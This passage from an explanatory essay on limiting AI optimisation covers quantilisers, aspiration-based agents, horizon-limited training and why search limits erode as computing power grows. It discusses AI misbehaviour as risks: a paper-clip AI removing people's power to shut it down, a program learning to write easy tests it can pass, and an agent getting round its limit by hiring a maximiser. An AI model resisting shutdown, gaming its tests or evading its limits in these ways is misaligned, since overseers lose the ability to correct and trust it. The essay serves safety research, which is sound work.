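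Researchers working on aspiration-based agents, another way of limiting optimisation, found a similar pattern in a simulation. An agent ranked 1,000 ways to spend a household's budget, using imprecise estimates of how much the household valued each good. With moderate errors, higher-ranked budgets were better on average all the way to the top. With much larger errors, average true value rose until about the 95th percentile and then fell sharply, so a budget at that percentile was better on average than the top-ranked one.

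A quantiliser is also unlikely to do anything that its base distribution almost never does. If the base distribution sets the lock's 30 dials at random, a quantiliser with $q$ at 1% has at most a $10^{-28}$ chance of opening it. Lowering $q$ can raise that chance, but it also loosens the bound on harm. The bound also weakens if the agent quantilises each step of a plan separately. With $q$ at 10%, a harmful sequence of five steps can become 100,000 times as likely as under the base distribution. Quantilising over whole policies keeps the factor at 10, if the designers have a trusted source of whole policies.

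Demski and Garrabrant ask where trusted distributions come from. Human behaviour is the natural candidate, but a program that imitates people may get rare and dangerous actions wrong. Some actions are also safe only because few people do them. One trader can sell all her shares without causing a crash, but a million copies of a program selling at the same moment might cause one.

### Agents that aim for a range

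*Aspiration-based* agents limit optimisation by aiming for an acceptable result instead of the best one. Simon's satisficer has only a minimum, so it can still accept a plan with an absurdly high estimated value. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) develops a method for agents that must keep several measures within acceptable limits at once. The user can set a maximum as well as a minimum.

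The strawberry grower can use a simple version with a single measure. Suppose she wants to earn 8 over the season rather than the maximum of 12. She works backwards to find the lowest and highest totals she could reach from each situation. Her final total can be from 5 to 9 if she picks in the first week, and from 0 to 12 if she tends. Both ranges include 8, so she may do either. If she picks, she earns 5 and then aims for another 3, which she gets by picking in both remaining weeks. If she tends, she can still reach 8 by picking in both remaining weeks.

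A maximiser has no choice of path, because only one earns 12. The grower can choose the safer way of earning 8, perhaps by picking first so that less fruit is left to rot. Designers of aspiration-based agents suggest using this freedom to favour cautious behaviour, such as actions with fewer side effects.

An agent with a moderate aim also has less reason to choose the plans whose value it overestimates most. If interview errors are heavy-tailed, an applicant who scores 2 is worth about 0.72 on average, far more than the typical top scorer. But, as with $q$, the manager needs some idea of the errors to set a good target.

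These agents give up any value above their range. Their guarantee also applies to the average result, which can hide extreme outcomes. No path earns the grower exactly 10, but she could average 10 with a five-in-six chance of earning 12 and a one-in-six chance of earning nothing. The method also saves little computation. To work out which aims are achievable, the agent must know the best and worst it can do from each situation, which requires the same kind of planning as maximising. For example, an agent that aims for a value of 1 on the lock still has to find the combination.

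A modest aim doesn't always lead to modest behaviour. One critic of limited optimisation imagined an AI whose only goal is to make a few trillion paper clips. If it expects people to shut it down before it finishes, the surest way to reach its goal may be to remove their power to interfere. Because the aspiration doesn't prevent this, the side conditions have to rule it out.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is pessimistic about limiting how much an agent optimises. Such limits rest on the intuition that finding a way to cheat takes more optimisation than doing the task properly. But a uniform limit weakens all of an agent's planning, including the harmless parts, so it would probably reduce performance too much for the safety gained. The manager's losses when her errors were normal illustrate this loss of performance. The paper describes limiting the horizon during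 training as more promising, because the agent then never learns from results beyond a certain number of steps.

For example, a program that writes tests and then writes code to pass them could learn to write easy tests, because these make the next step easier. If its trainers reward the tests only for an overseer's approval, the program gains nothing from making the next step easier. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites experiments by Sebastian Farquhar and others in which this kind of training prevented language models from cheating over several steps. The training doesn't remove Turner's worry, since the program could still learn to write tests that only look good to the overseer.

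### Limits an agent has and limits it keeps

Every bounded agent searches less than a perfect maximiser, and some limited searches give the same protection as a quantiliser. If an agent draws $N$ plans from a trusted source and takes the one with the highest estimated value, no plan is more than $N$ times as likely to be chosen as it would be in a single draw from the source. A quantiliser with $q = 1/N$ gives the same guarantee.

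The difference lies in what determines $N$, the number of plans the agent considers. If one plan in a trillion is a disaster that looks excellent, an agent with time to consider a million plans picks such a plan about once in a million decisions. If its computing power doubles every year and it uses all of that power to consider more plans, then after 20 years it considers about a trillion plans and picks a disaster about 65% of the time. An agent designed to stop at 100 plans picks a disaster at most once in ten billion decisions, however fast its computer becomes. It can still use a faster computer to improve its predictions.

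An accidental limit can also fail without faster hardware. A better search method can find the overrated plans sooner without examining more plans. An agent that learns from past decisions or shares results with copies of itself may search far more than its designers allowed for in any single decision.

Hare's rules compensate for limits that people happen to have. The archangel doesn't need them, and people would need them less if they could think faster. Juan's devotion has a different basis. Linda could be hurt by his calculating her welfare even if he did it instantly and correctly, so he would have reason to keep to that devotion however good at calculating he became. Turner hopes that an agent that cares about diamonds would similarly refuse to search in ways that might fool it. Such a limit can survive an increase in ability, but only if the agent keeps the value that supports it and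 can still recognise the searches it should avoid.

A limit built into a program lasts only as long as people choose to keep it. The manager whose errors are normally distributed gains by raising her standard from the top 100 to the top ten, and a firm whose estimates have worked well so far will be tempted to do the same. It may not discover that its errors are heavy-tailed until it has searched far enough to find an extreme one. The agent could also get round its limit by building or hiring a maximiser. A quantiliser is protected against this to the extent that such actions are rare in its base distribution. An aspiration-based agent needs a separate rule against it, since a maximiser with the right instructions might deliver exactly the result the agent aims for.
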